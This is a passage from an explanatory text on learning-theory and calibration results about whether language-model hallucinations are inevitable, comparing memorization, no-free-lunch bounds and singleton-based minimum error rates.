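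A bound on query lengths limits the size of the opponent's query pool, because the number of short strings is finite. Suppose the bound guarantees that at least 96% of queries have n characters or fewer, and let k be the number of strings that short. If the pool holds N equally likely queries, at most k of them can be that short, so k/N must be at least 0.96, and N can be no larger than k/0.96. In Theorem 29, Suzuki and colleagues apply the no-free-lunch argument to the largest pool that the length bound permits.

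If 96% at n characters is all that anyone knows about the lengths, the largest pool has 2,132 queries in the two-letter case and about 4.6 × 10²⁸ in the case with 27 characters. With half as many examples as there are queries in the pool, any trainer can still face an expected error of at least 1/2. (Theorem 29 prints the limit as the full size of the pool, but the result it relies on covers only training sets up to half that size.)

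So with 27 characters and 20-character queries, even 2 × 10²⁸ examples are not enough in the worst case, whatever the architecture. The memorizer's 2 × 10³³ examples are about 90,000 times as many, partly because they achieve a lower error. That gap is large, but both numbers grow exponentially with query length. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the worst-case data requirement of any algorithm is almost the same as that of the trivial one.

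### Enough data for each distribution, or for all of them

Theorem 21 shows that enough data will bring the error below any target for every distribution, but by Theorem 27 no fixed amount of data does this for all distributions. Both can be true because the amount needed can depend on the distribution. The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did for the exam's answer sheets and answer keys in the first section.

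If there are N equally likely queries and an empty reply is never acceptable, the memorizer's expected hallucination probability after m examples is (1 − 1/N)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows.

| Training examples | 1,000 equally likely queries | 100,000 equally likely queries | 10 million equally likely queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | below 0.01% | 37% | 99% |
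| 10 million | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 37% |

The error eventually becomes negligible as one goes down any column, which is the non-uniform guarantee. But every row has high errors further to the right, and they would get as close to 100% as one likes if the table continued to even larger pools.

A length bound makes the uniform guarantee possible because, with a finite alphabet, a distribution can spread most of its probability over an enormous number of strings only if many of them are long. Suzuki and colleagues don't regard the need for such a bound as a practical obstacle. Query length is a single number, and one can learn its distribution without knowing anything about syntax or meaning.

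The non-uniform guarantee has a longer history in statistics, where it is called consistency. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David discuss a nearly identical algorithm, Memorize, which stores its examples and predicts the most common label it has seen for each input. They leave the proof that it is consistent as an exercise. They doubt that Memorize should be called a learner, since it never uses its examples to predict labels for inputs it hasn't seen, and they treat its consistency as a reason to question whether consistency is a good test of learning.

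They give another reason to think the guarantee is weak. Suppose a learning method comes with an upper bound on its own error. If we discard its result and memorize the data whenever the bound isn't low enough, the combined method is consistent, but it is no better than the original on any dataset that people can realistically collect. Consistency is therefore little help in choosing between two training methods.

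The non-uniform half of Theorem 21 also doesn't help a developer diagnose a model that still makes too many mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that someone who knows only that a method is consistent can't tell how many more examples it needs, and a developer relying on this result has the same problem. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens might need twice as much data or 10²⁰ times as much, and the theorem is compatible with either.

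### What assumptions about language could add

Suzuki and colleagues built the memorizer to prove that the diagonal argument implies no positive lower bound on the probability of error, even with no assumptions about the ground truth. From this they infer that the errors people see in practice must come from the data or the algorithms. They don't recommend the memorizer for practical use.

They also warn against treating the enormous sample sizes as estimates of what real models need, because they consider worst-case analysis too pessimistic for typical situations. They take the no-free-lunch bounds as evidence that a theory of language models must make assumptions about natural language, because without them no method can do much better than rote memorization.

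The opponent in those bounds assigns answers at random, so knowing the answer to one question never helps with another. But real questions are often related. Someone who has learned to add doesn't need to see every sum, and "when do you open" has the same answer as "what time do you open". The memorizer has to see both phrasings because it treats them as unrelated strings.

An example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David indicates how much an assumption of this kind could save. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, and that some computer program of at most 1,000 bits gives all the right ones. A learner can search for a program of that size that fits the training data. The number of examples it needs is about

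(1000 + log(2/δ)) / ε².

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this is roughly 100,000. The number holds for every query distribution, however long the queries are, so the learner doesn't need a length bound. The reduction comes entirely from ruling out nearly all the ground truths the opponent could otherwise choose.

The assumption has its own drawbacks. The search may have to go through as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A thousand bits is also only 125 bytes, or about two lines of text. That may be enough for a rule such as how to add, but a program that answers questions about people's birthdays has to contain the birthdays. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the program, which is much better than growing exponentially with the length of the query, but a ground truth full of unrelated facts would still take a lot of data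 to learn.

Nobody has yet found an assumption that is true of natural language and simple enough to use in such a proof. In slides for a May 2025 talk, Suzuki and colleagues wrote that it would be difficult for humans to find good assumptions.

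## Why both results are true, and whether a small probability is negligible

Theorems 8 and 21 of Suzuki and colleagues both apply to a ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. The table of models and inputs shows how those failures can still be arbitrarily improbable.

Under the cumulative ground truth, the model in row k fails on input k and on every later input. If a model is right on inputs 1 to N, it must be in row N + 1 or later, because every model in the first N rows fails on at least one of those inputs. Its guaranteed failures therefore all come after input N. Such a model exists for every N, since a program can store N answers in a table.

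Let T(N) be the probability that a query drawn from μ comes after input N on the list. The probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, so T(N) approaches zero as N grows. For a model h in row k that is right on the first N inputs,

T(k − 1) ≤ HP(h) ≤ T(N).

The left side is the probability of the failures that the diagonal argument guarantees, and the right side is the probability of all queries on which the model could still be wrong.

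If μ gives every string a positive probability, the left side is above zero for every model, so no model is free of error. But the guaranteed minimum shrinks further down the list and eventually falls below any positive number, just as the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do without ever reaching zero. Training replaces one model with another, and the diagonal argument doesn't rule out reaching a model far enough down the list that its minimum is below any threshold we choose.

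*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* objects that the infinite list is unrealistic. Real inputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and enough data and resources could in theory remove every error. In the notation above, T(N) is then exactly zero from some N onward. But that N is enormous, since with 100 symbols and messages of up to 30,000 characters, the table would need about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

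### How fast the remaining probability shrinks

The size of T(N) depends on how μ spreads its probability. The construction works for any ordering of the inputs, so the queries can be numbered from most to least common. In the first of the two distributions below, the i-th query has probability 2⁻ⁱ. In the second, its probability is proportional to i^(−1.1), which leaves much more for rare queries. Neither distribution is based on measurements of real queries.

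| Queries answered correctly (N) | T(N) if the i-th query has probability 2⁻ⁱ | T(N) if it is proportional to i^(−1.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 70% |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 47% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 24% |
| 10¹² | practically zero | 6% |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | practically zero | 1% |

Suzuki and colleagues use the first distribution to illustrate how their theorems are compatible. (They number the queries from 0, so their printed probabilities add up to 2. Halving them all corrects this.) Each further correct answer halves the remaining probability of hallucination, and 20 correct answers are enough for most purposes.

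In the second distribution, T(N) is approximately 0.94 × N^(−0.1). Halving it takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as many correct answers. Reducing it to one in a million takes about 6 × 10⁵⁹ correct answers.

For other distributions, the remainder shrinks even more slowly. If T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on is any sequence that starts at 1 and decreases to zero, however slowly, then giving the i-th query the probability T(i − 1) − T(i) leaves a remainder of exactly T(i) after the first i queries. The non-uniform half of Theorem 21 covers all of these distributions because it guarantees only that the error probability approaches zero, not how fast.

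The 24% in the table is an upper bound, because a model that is right on the million most common queries may be right on many others too. The diagonal argument guarantees errors only from the model's own row number onward. For the 35-gigabyte version of Llama 3 discussed earlier, that number is around 2 to the power of 280 billion if the list of models runs from the shortest program to the longest. Even under the slow distribution, the probability of a query that far down the list has more than eight billion zeros after the decimal point. So a distribution with many rare queries can make errors very hard to remove by memorization, but with this ordering the diagonal argument accounts for practically none of them.

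### From infinitely many failures to "pervasive" failure

Mohsin and colleagues infer that hallucination is pervasive from a theorem that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. The theorem is true, since Xu and colleagues had already proved it, but Mohsin and colleagues' own proof doesn't establish it. The proof defines the ground truth on input k to contradict model number k mod (k + 1). Dividing k by k + 1 always leaves a remainder of k, so the proof contradicts each model on only one input.

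A small change to the construction guarantees that every model fails infinitely often. The ground truth now contradicts model 1 on input 1, models 1 and 2 on inputs 2 and 3 respectively, models 1 to 3 on inputs 4 to 6, and so on. However, the share of inputs on which a given model is guaranteed to fail shrinks towards zero. For model 1, it is 0.14% of the first million inputs (1,414 failures) and about 0.00014% of the first trillion.

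Failures can be rare in use even under the cumulative ground truth, where that share approaches 100% instead. If the i-th string is queried with probability 2⁻ⁱ, a model that is right on only the first 20 strings fails on about one query in a million, even though it is wrong on nearly every possible string.

Mohsin and colleagues also connect their theorems to what people ask, pointing out that users naturally ask whether a loop will terminate. They prove that any program that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether other programs ever stop running must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a table could correct those verdicts, and the corrected program would be right about every program, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

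However, a table can also hold the right verdicts for any finite collection of programs, so the theorem is consistent with a model that is right about every loop anyone has ever written. The theorem also applies only to models that must answer yes or no, and a chatbot can reply that it can't tell.

Suzuki and colleagues make a broader comparison to computability. There are uncountably many functions that no computer can compute, but computers are still useful because people mostly want computable functions.

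### The analogy with data compression

Suzuki and colleagues use information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data, to argue that very improbable errors don't matter in practice. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, one of the field's foundations, establishes how far one can compress a message.

Suppose that a coin lands heads 10% of the time and we want to store the results of 1,000 tosses. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, so giving each one a label of the same length takes 1,000 bits. If we label only the records with at most 130 heads, about 553 bits are enough. This leaves out nearly all the possible records, but we lose data only about once in a thousand attempts, because the coin rarely lands heads more than 130 times.

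According to the theorem, longer records can be compressed even further. The number of bits per toss can get arbitrarily close to a quantity called the entropy, which is about 0.47 for this coin, while the probability of losing the data falls below any positive level. Information theorists call that risk negligible, no matter how many records the code omits. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can also be negligible in any field where people already apply information theory without practical problems.

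They concede that it is no longer a mathematical question whether people should accept errors that are infinite in number but very improbable, and that the answer can depend on the domain.

The comparison is also weak because the encoder in Shannon's own proof, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), doesn't discard improbable messages. It gives the probable messages short codes and the rest longer ones. Every message arrives intact, but the improbable ones take longer to send. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to handle an unusual question more slowly, perhaps by looking up the answer or passing the question to a person, rather than to answer it wrongly.

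Even the code that drops records can detect its own failures by checking whether a record has more than 130 heads. The Rote Memorizer from the previous section can detect its own by checking whether a query is in its table. Neither theorem requires a model to identify the questions it will get wrong.

The two probabilities also shrink at different speeds. In coding, the probability of error typically falls exponentially as the blocks get longer, so engineers can make it very small with blocks of practical length. For example, going from 1,000 tosses to 2,000, at nearly the same number of bits per toss, cuts the risk of losing data from about 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in a million. Under the slow distribution above, doubling the number of memorized answers reduces the remaining probability by only about 7%.

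### How small is small enough

Engineers who use information theory don't treat every small probability as negligible either, but work out what error probability they can tolerate from how much data they handle. Suzuki and colleagues take their statement of Shannon's theorem from MacKay's textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In it, MacKay considers a disk drive that handles a gigabyte a day for ten years. A useful drive should corrupt nothing in its lifetime, so he requires an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ per bit or less. The drive handles roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits in ten years, so an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵ gives about a 3% chance of even one error. If the probability were one in a million, the drive would corrupt about 8,000 bits every day.

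The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. At a billion queries a day, a hallucination probability of one in a million means 1,000 wrong answers a day. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If each message counts as a query, the same probability would mean at least 2,500 wrong answers a day and over 900,000 a year. Keeping the expected number below one a day would require a probability under 4 in 10 billion.

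But a user who sends 20 messages a day would wait about 137 years, on average, for a wrong answer. Whether one in a million is negligible therefore depends partly on who is judging it, a user who sees a few thousand answers a year or the company responsible for all users' answers.

Length matters too. Suppose that an answer contains 50 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is

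1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

To get the chance of any error in a 50-claim answer down to 1%, each claim would need an error probability of about 0.02%. Independence is a strong assumption here. With a 1% error probability per claim, only 1% of answers would contain an error if the errors always occurred together, and 50% would if no two ever did. The average would be half a false claim per answer regardless.

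Suzuki and colleagues define hallucination probability over whole outputs, each of which is either acceptable or not. A 1% target in their theorem is therefore much stricter for a long report than for a one-word answer. A developer who measures a 1% error rate per claim hasn't met that target for answers with dozens of claims.

Neither calculation distinguishes a harmless mistake from a dangerous one. If an error on query s does harm c(s), the expected harm per query is

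Σ μ(s) · c(s), summed over the failure set.

The hallucination probability equals the expected harm per query when every error does one unit of harm. Suppose a pharmacy could use either of two chatbots. The first is wrong on 1% of queries, always about opening hours, and each mistake costs a customer $10. The second is wrong on 0.01% of queries, always about doses, and each mistake does $100,000 of harm on average. The second chatbot makes a hundredth as many mistakes, but its expected harm is $10 per query, compared with 10 cents for the first.

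If a single error can do at most C harm, the expected harm is at most C times the hallucination probability. Theorem 21 then lets us make the expected harm as small as we like, though a large C requires a much smaller hallucination probability and so more data. If harm has no maximum, this guarantee fails. For example, if the i-th query has probability 2⁻ⁱ and an error on it does harm 2ⁱ, each failed query adds exactly 1 to the expected harm. A model that fails on infinitely many queries then has infinite expected harm, however improbable those failures are. The example is artificial, but it shows that an infinite set of failures with a tiny probability can still matter if harm grows as fast as probability falls.

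Xu and colleagues argue that errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable. They claim, as a direct corollary of their theorems, that nobody can use language models to make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as a knowledge base or human control. But this follows from the theorems only if the highest acceptable probability of error is exactly zero, a standard that human decision-makers don't meet either. Any other standard requires comparing probabilities, which the theorems don't supply. There may still be good reasons to keep people in charge of such decisions, but those reasons have to come from measured error rates and the harm that errors do.

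### What to blame for the errors that users see

Suzuki and colleagues attribute hallucinations in practice to the dataset or the algorithm, not to the limit proved by the diagonal argument, so their advice in slides from May 2025 is to "continue improving the dataset and algorithm".

If a model has an error rate of 5%, the diagonal argument can't explain why the rate is 5% instead of 1%, because some other dataset and algorithm would give a lower rate on the same ground truth and queries. At most, it explains why the rate isn't exactly zero. Xu and colleagues might not disagree, since they describe computational complexity as only one of many causes of hallucination and note that imperfect training data can cause errors even on computationally easy tasks.

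The other half of the conclusion is much less informative than it appears. An algorithm produces a trained model from a dataset, so any avoidable error can be attributed to the algorithm or the dataset. Suzuki and colleagues use both categories broadly, counting a shortage of data as a problem with the dataset and a lack of computing time as a problem with the algorithm. They also state that their conclusion holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare the required dataset and algorithm. An error that would take 10³³ more examples to remove is then a data problem in the same sense as a misprint in a training document, although a developer can act only on the misprint.

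*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* draws a more useful distinction, between errors that contradict the training data and errors on questions the data doesn't answer. It calls the first kind false memorization, which further training can in principle correct because the data contains finitely many facts. In the second kind, the model has to generalize, and several generalizations may fit everything it has seen, so past examples can't guarantee that it picks the right one. A developer with access to the training data can check which kind of error occurred, at least for simple facts.

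The paper also argues that the missing data can't always be collected. No system can gather and memorize all facts, it says, so even developers with an excellent algorithm may be unable to improve the dataset enough. Some facts exist only in private records, and many others were never written down. The theorem of Suzuki and colleagues assumes an unlimited supply of correct examples.

Mohsin and colleagues try to put a number on the difficulty. They consider m unrelated yes-or-no facts whose answers follow no pattern, and they state that learning them to within an error of ε, with confidence 1 − δ, takes a number of examples proportional to at least

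(m / ε²) · log(m/δ).

The factor 1/ε² overstates the number of examples needed if the examples contain no mistakes. When all m facts are equally common, m · ln(m/δ) examples include every fact with probability at least 1 − δ, and a memorizer then makes no errors. For a million facts and a δ of 5%, that is about 17 million examples, which is easily feasible.

Learning arbitrary facts takes many examples when some of the facts are rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a particular fact at least once, a trainer needs about 3/p examples, where p is the probability that an example contains it. If p is one in ten trillion, that is 30 trillion examples, about as many as the tokens in the pretraining data of DeepSeek's larger V4 model. A single fact this rare hardly affects the error probability, but a very large number of them can together make up a noticeable share of what people ask.

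This limit comes from missing information, as in the no-free-lunch bounds, not from the diagonal argument. It depends on how often each fact comes up, so it can give an actual error rate.

*Innovation* argues that the hallucination rate need not fall to zero even with a very large corpus. One of the paper's own lower bounds on hallucination becomes trivial once the corpus is large enough, so it relies here on a result of Kalai and Vempala, which requires a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen statements. Suzuki and colleagues treat Kalai and Vempala's work as outside their scope because, they say, it concerns training data that differs from the real world. Xu and colleagues, however, describe the same work as showing that training a model to predict text accurately leads to hallucination even when the training data is perfect.

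## Minimum error rates from facts that are rare in the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume that everything in a model's training data is true, but still find a minimum rate at which certain models produce false statements. The minimum comes from true statements that are missing from the training data. Their main example is sentences that report who ate what, when, where and why. A model can learn how such sentences usually go, but it can't work out from the ones it has seen whether Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

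In their setting, a source produces documents independently, each with at most one statement. As in the first section, a statement is a fact if the source can produce it and false otherwise. The model is trained on n documents from the source and then produces statements without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the probability that such a statement is false.

### Estimating what the data lacks

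The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source contains a statement that is absent from the training data. It can't be observed directly because it depends on statements that nobody has collected. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of statements that appear exactly once in the data, called singletons, divided by the number of observations. If there are 200 singletons in 1,000 observations, the estimate is 20%.

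This works because a singleton's statement appears nowhere else in the data. Of the 1,000 observations, only the 200 singletons would have been new if they had come last, so the next observation should be new about 20% of the time.

In symbols, if the source produces statement i with probability qᵢ, then

expected singleton rate = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1),

expected missing mass = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^n.

Averaged over samples of n observations, the singleton rate and the missing mass differ by at most 1/n. The gap can be larger in a particular sample, but Kalai and Vempala cite a limit on it that holds for every source. With 95% probability, the singleton rate is within about 16 percentage points of the missing mass for 1,000 observations, and within about half a point for a million. The gap is usually much smaller than this limit.

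### Calibration and the minimum rate

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to models that produce statements. They group statements that the model gives the same probability, then compare each group's total probability under the model with its total under the source. The model is calibrated if the totals match for every group. Its miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it lies between 0 and 100%.

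The table compares four models when the missing mass is 20% and false statements vastly outnumber facts.

| What the model does | Probability of an unseen statement | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks a training statement at random | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Picks any plausible statement at random | nearly 100% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Picks a training statement at random 80% of the time and an unseen one at random 20% of the time | 20% | 0% | nearly 20% |
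| Matches the source exactly | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The first model avoids errors by giving up calibration. The second has learned nothing and is still perfectly calibrated, so calibration is a weak requirement. The last is calibrated and never wrong, but building it would require knowing which unseen statements are true, and this can't be determined from the training data.

Kalai and Vempala express that ignorance as an assumption, which they call regular facts: given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. For their simplest bound, they also assume that the source gives all unseen statements the same probability on average. The ground truth is not the least favorable one, as in a diagonal argument, but a random draw from many possible ones. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over that draw and the training data,

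hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where R is the largest possible ratio of facts to false statements.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, the model is calibrated, and there are a million false statements for every fact. With a million observations and δ at 1%, the last two terms add up to about 0.65 percentage points, so the hallucination rate is at least 19.3%. With only 1,000 observations, the last term alone is 19.6 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.4%.

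The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability as the source does. (A group can mix seen and unseen statements, but there are too few seen ones to make much difference.) It then shows that nearly all of that probability falls on false statements, because few unseen statements are facts and the model can't tell which ones are. The bound can't be much higher in general, because the third model in the table is calibrated and hallucinates at almost exactly the singleton rate.

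### Prompts and "I don't know"

Users ask questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to both in 2025, by comparing the task of producing an answer with the task of judging one. In the judging task, half of the responses are valid ones from the training source and half are random wrong ones. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a response if the model gives that response a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. They prove that

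error rate ≥ 2 × (share of responses misjudged) − V/E − miscalibration,

where V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. Miscalibration now means only the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to the accepted responses.

The factor of two arises because valid and wrong responses each make up only half of the judging task. If the judge accepts a wrong response to some prompt, the model produces that response with a probability above 1/E. This is at least twice the response's chance of appearing as the test item for that prompt, which is at most 1/(2E).

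Now suppose the judge rejects valid responses that the source produces with total probability r. These responses make up r/2 of the test. A calibrated model also gives the rejected responses a total probability of r. At most V/E of this goes to valid responses, because there are at most V of them per prompt and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Wrong responses therefore get at least r − V/E.

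For example, suppose a model whose training data never mentions a certain person gives each of 365 dates the same chance of being her birthday. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and therefore misjudges half of the test. The right date and "I don't know" are the two valid responses, so the error rate is at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

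The error rate in this theorem is the hallucination probability from the first section, with prompts drawn from a query distribution μ. The theorem assumes that the training prompts also come from μ, an assumption Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic.

To recover the link with rare facts, they consider questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The source sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know", which always counts as valid. A singleton is now a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

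error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, this gives a calibrated model a minimum error rate of about 18.9% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million.

So adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. Suppose the source answers half of all birthday questions and abstains on the rest. When asked about an unfamiliar person, the calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct also abstains half the time and invents a date the other half. A reliable model would abstain when it hasn't learned the answer, but the abstentions in the data reflect what the writers didn't know.

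Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The singleton rate is a share of observations, not of distinct facts, so this example is easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 examples give the birthdays of 100 people, 20 of whom appear once and 80 of whom appear in the other 980 examples. A fifth of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 2%, and the missing mass is also about 2%. The minimum error rate weights questions by how often people ask them, and most questions are about the 80 people who appear repeatedly.

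### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

These bounds matter only if real models are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes them so. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p) over the examples, where p is the probability the model gives to an example. If the model gives too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, then multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore has none of this miscalibration at a minimum of the loss.

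The loss in this argument is an average over the whole source, not over the training sample. A model that reproduces its sample exactly would have the lowest possible loss on that sample, but its miscalibration would equal the missing mass. So the argument applies only to models that have not overfitted. Consistent with this argument, OpenAI's multiple-choice tests found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so. But choosing among four options is a much narrower test than Kalai and Vempala need. Their argument concerns calibration over all statements, which they concede is infeasible to compute for many models.

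A model that is not calibrated can predict text accurately and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates on less than 1% of its outputs. Its loss per document is at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, higher than the ordinary model's, which is a small difference for a long document. Further training would remove this difference, but it would also make the model calibrated and bring back the hallucinations.

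### Models that go beyond their training data

In *Innovation*, Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava ask whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define the innovation rate, g(U), as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contains only facts. They show that the converse nearly holds.

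Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. Under the regular facts assumption, each unseen statement has the same chance q of being a fact. The expected number of facts among them is q|U|, which can't exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. On average, then, at most g(U) × K/|U| of the model's probability falls on unseen facts.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a guarantee. It states that a quantity that is never negative reaches 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, less than g(U) × K/(δ|U|) falls on unseen facts, and the rest of the innovation rate consists of hallucinations:

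hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

Suppose there are 1,000 facts and 100 million unseen statements, and the model has an innovation rate of 20%. If δ is 1%, its hallucination rate is at least 19.98%.

This bound becomes empty when δ is as small as K/|U|, which is 0.001% in the example. Das and Srivastava therefore prove a second one, which holds with probability at least 1 − K/|U|:

hallucination rate ≥ g(U)/(K + 1).

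If no unseen statement has more than g(U)/(K + 1) of the model's probability, the K or fewer facts can account for at most K/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, so at least 1/(K + 1) of it is false. If some unseen statement has more, that statement alone is almost certainly false. In the example, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.999%, but the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only 0.02%.

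Neither bound contains the number of training examples, n. By contrast, if Kalai and Vempala assume only regular facts, their bound subtracts K(n + 1)/(δ|U|). In the example, this term reaches 100% at 999 observations, so the bound is uninformative for larger datasets. Das and Srivastava nevertheless conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates.

The condition "once a model innovates" is essential. More data can lower the innovation rate, and then both bounds fall with it. Das and Srivastava do connect the innovation rate to the missing mass p(U), but only loosely:

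g(U) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − miscalibration.

With 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, a calibrated model must have an innovation rate of at least 0.02%. The result is therefore best read as a statement about new output, whatever the size of the training data, not as a prediction that the error rate will stay high.

They also tested the connection on simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation rates closely followed hallucination rates, according to human labels and four language models acting as judges. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured whether the output made sense, not whether it was true.

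### Experiments with singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate and calibration separately. To set the singleton rate, they drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts can have very many copies, and then sampled the training data from all the copies. By changing one parameter, they could make the data highly repetitive or almost entirely singletons.

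The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records. A generated record that didn't match a real film counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

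This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because miscalibration rose too and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they use the bound as a qualitative guide. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of singletons, because more repetition in a dataset of fixed size means fewer distinct facts, so the models with low singleton rates had less to learn.

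To change calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed, Miao and Kearns altered the trained bigram models as if some training records had appeared one extra time. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 records, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doing it for all records had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies with seven attributes each. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to less hallucination and faster learning.

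In one experiment with a singleton rate of about 28%, the smallest model was trained normally for two thirds of the run, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, its miscalibration rose, and its accuracy on direct prompts, such as a request for someone's birthday, stayed about the same. Without the repetition, its accuracy continued to improve slowly, but its hallucination rate remained high.

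The effect depended on the type of transformer:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-small and T5-large | little or no change | less hallucination | little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8–10% less hallucination | more hallucination | little or no change |

Making a model less calibrated does not reliably make it hallucinate less. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to have a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. A model can also be miscalibrated because it gives unseen statements too much probability.

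Even where repetition reduced hallucination, its benefit to users is doubtful. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models generated freely, and a model can improve on that measure by producing familiar biographies more often. They warn that a model may become prone to bringing up the repeated facts. Users who ask about a particular person need the model to recall facts about that person better, and repetition did not improve accuracy on such prompts.

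### How a minimum rate can shrink to zero

The missing mass is also an upper limit on the error probability of Suzuki and colleagues' Rote Memorizer. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, it is approximately a lower limit on the error probability of a calibrated model. Both limits approach zero as the data grows, provided the source of the data stays the same.

The decline is slow if the source has many rare facts, as in the earlier power-law example. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of data, while Suzuki and colleagues describe what happens as the amount grows without limit.

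The memorizer also avoids the minimum error rate, however much training data it has, because it never states anything new. Its error probability is up to the missing mass if blank replies count as failures, as Suzuki and colleagues define them, but zero if they count as acceptable, as Kalai and Vempala do.

Unlike the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, the singleton rate lets developers estimate how much is still missing at the current amount of data. But singletons are hard to count in a real corpus because one has to recognize the same fact in different wordings. The observations also have to be independent. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, and if they removed every repetition, the singleton rate would be 100% regardless of the missing mass. These papers' figures of 20% for birthdays and one half for posts about lunches are illustrations, not measurements.

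The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts also rules out generalization. A model that has learned how numbers work can correctly state that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has ever written this down, because the training data makes some unseen inequalities far more likely to be true than others. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their theorem and see no statistical reason for models to get them wrong.

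They also prove a version for facts with a slight pattern, in which an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. One of the subtracted terms grows in proportion to r, which weakens the bound. If many people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound is useless. This is appropriate, because a model could learn their habits and guess correctly.

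### Which facts and which models the bounds concern

Kalai and Vempala's result applies separately to each type of fact, so a model can have a high minimum error rate for one type and none for another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give examples in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of their 2025 paper. Capital cities appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound is uninformative. Celebrities' birthdays are similar. But another person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and details from the minutes of a town meeting may appear nowhere else.

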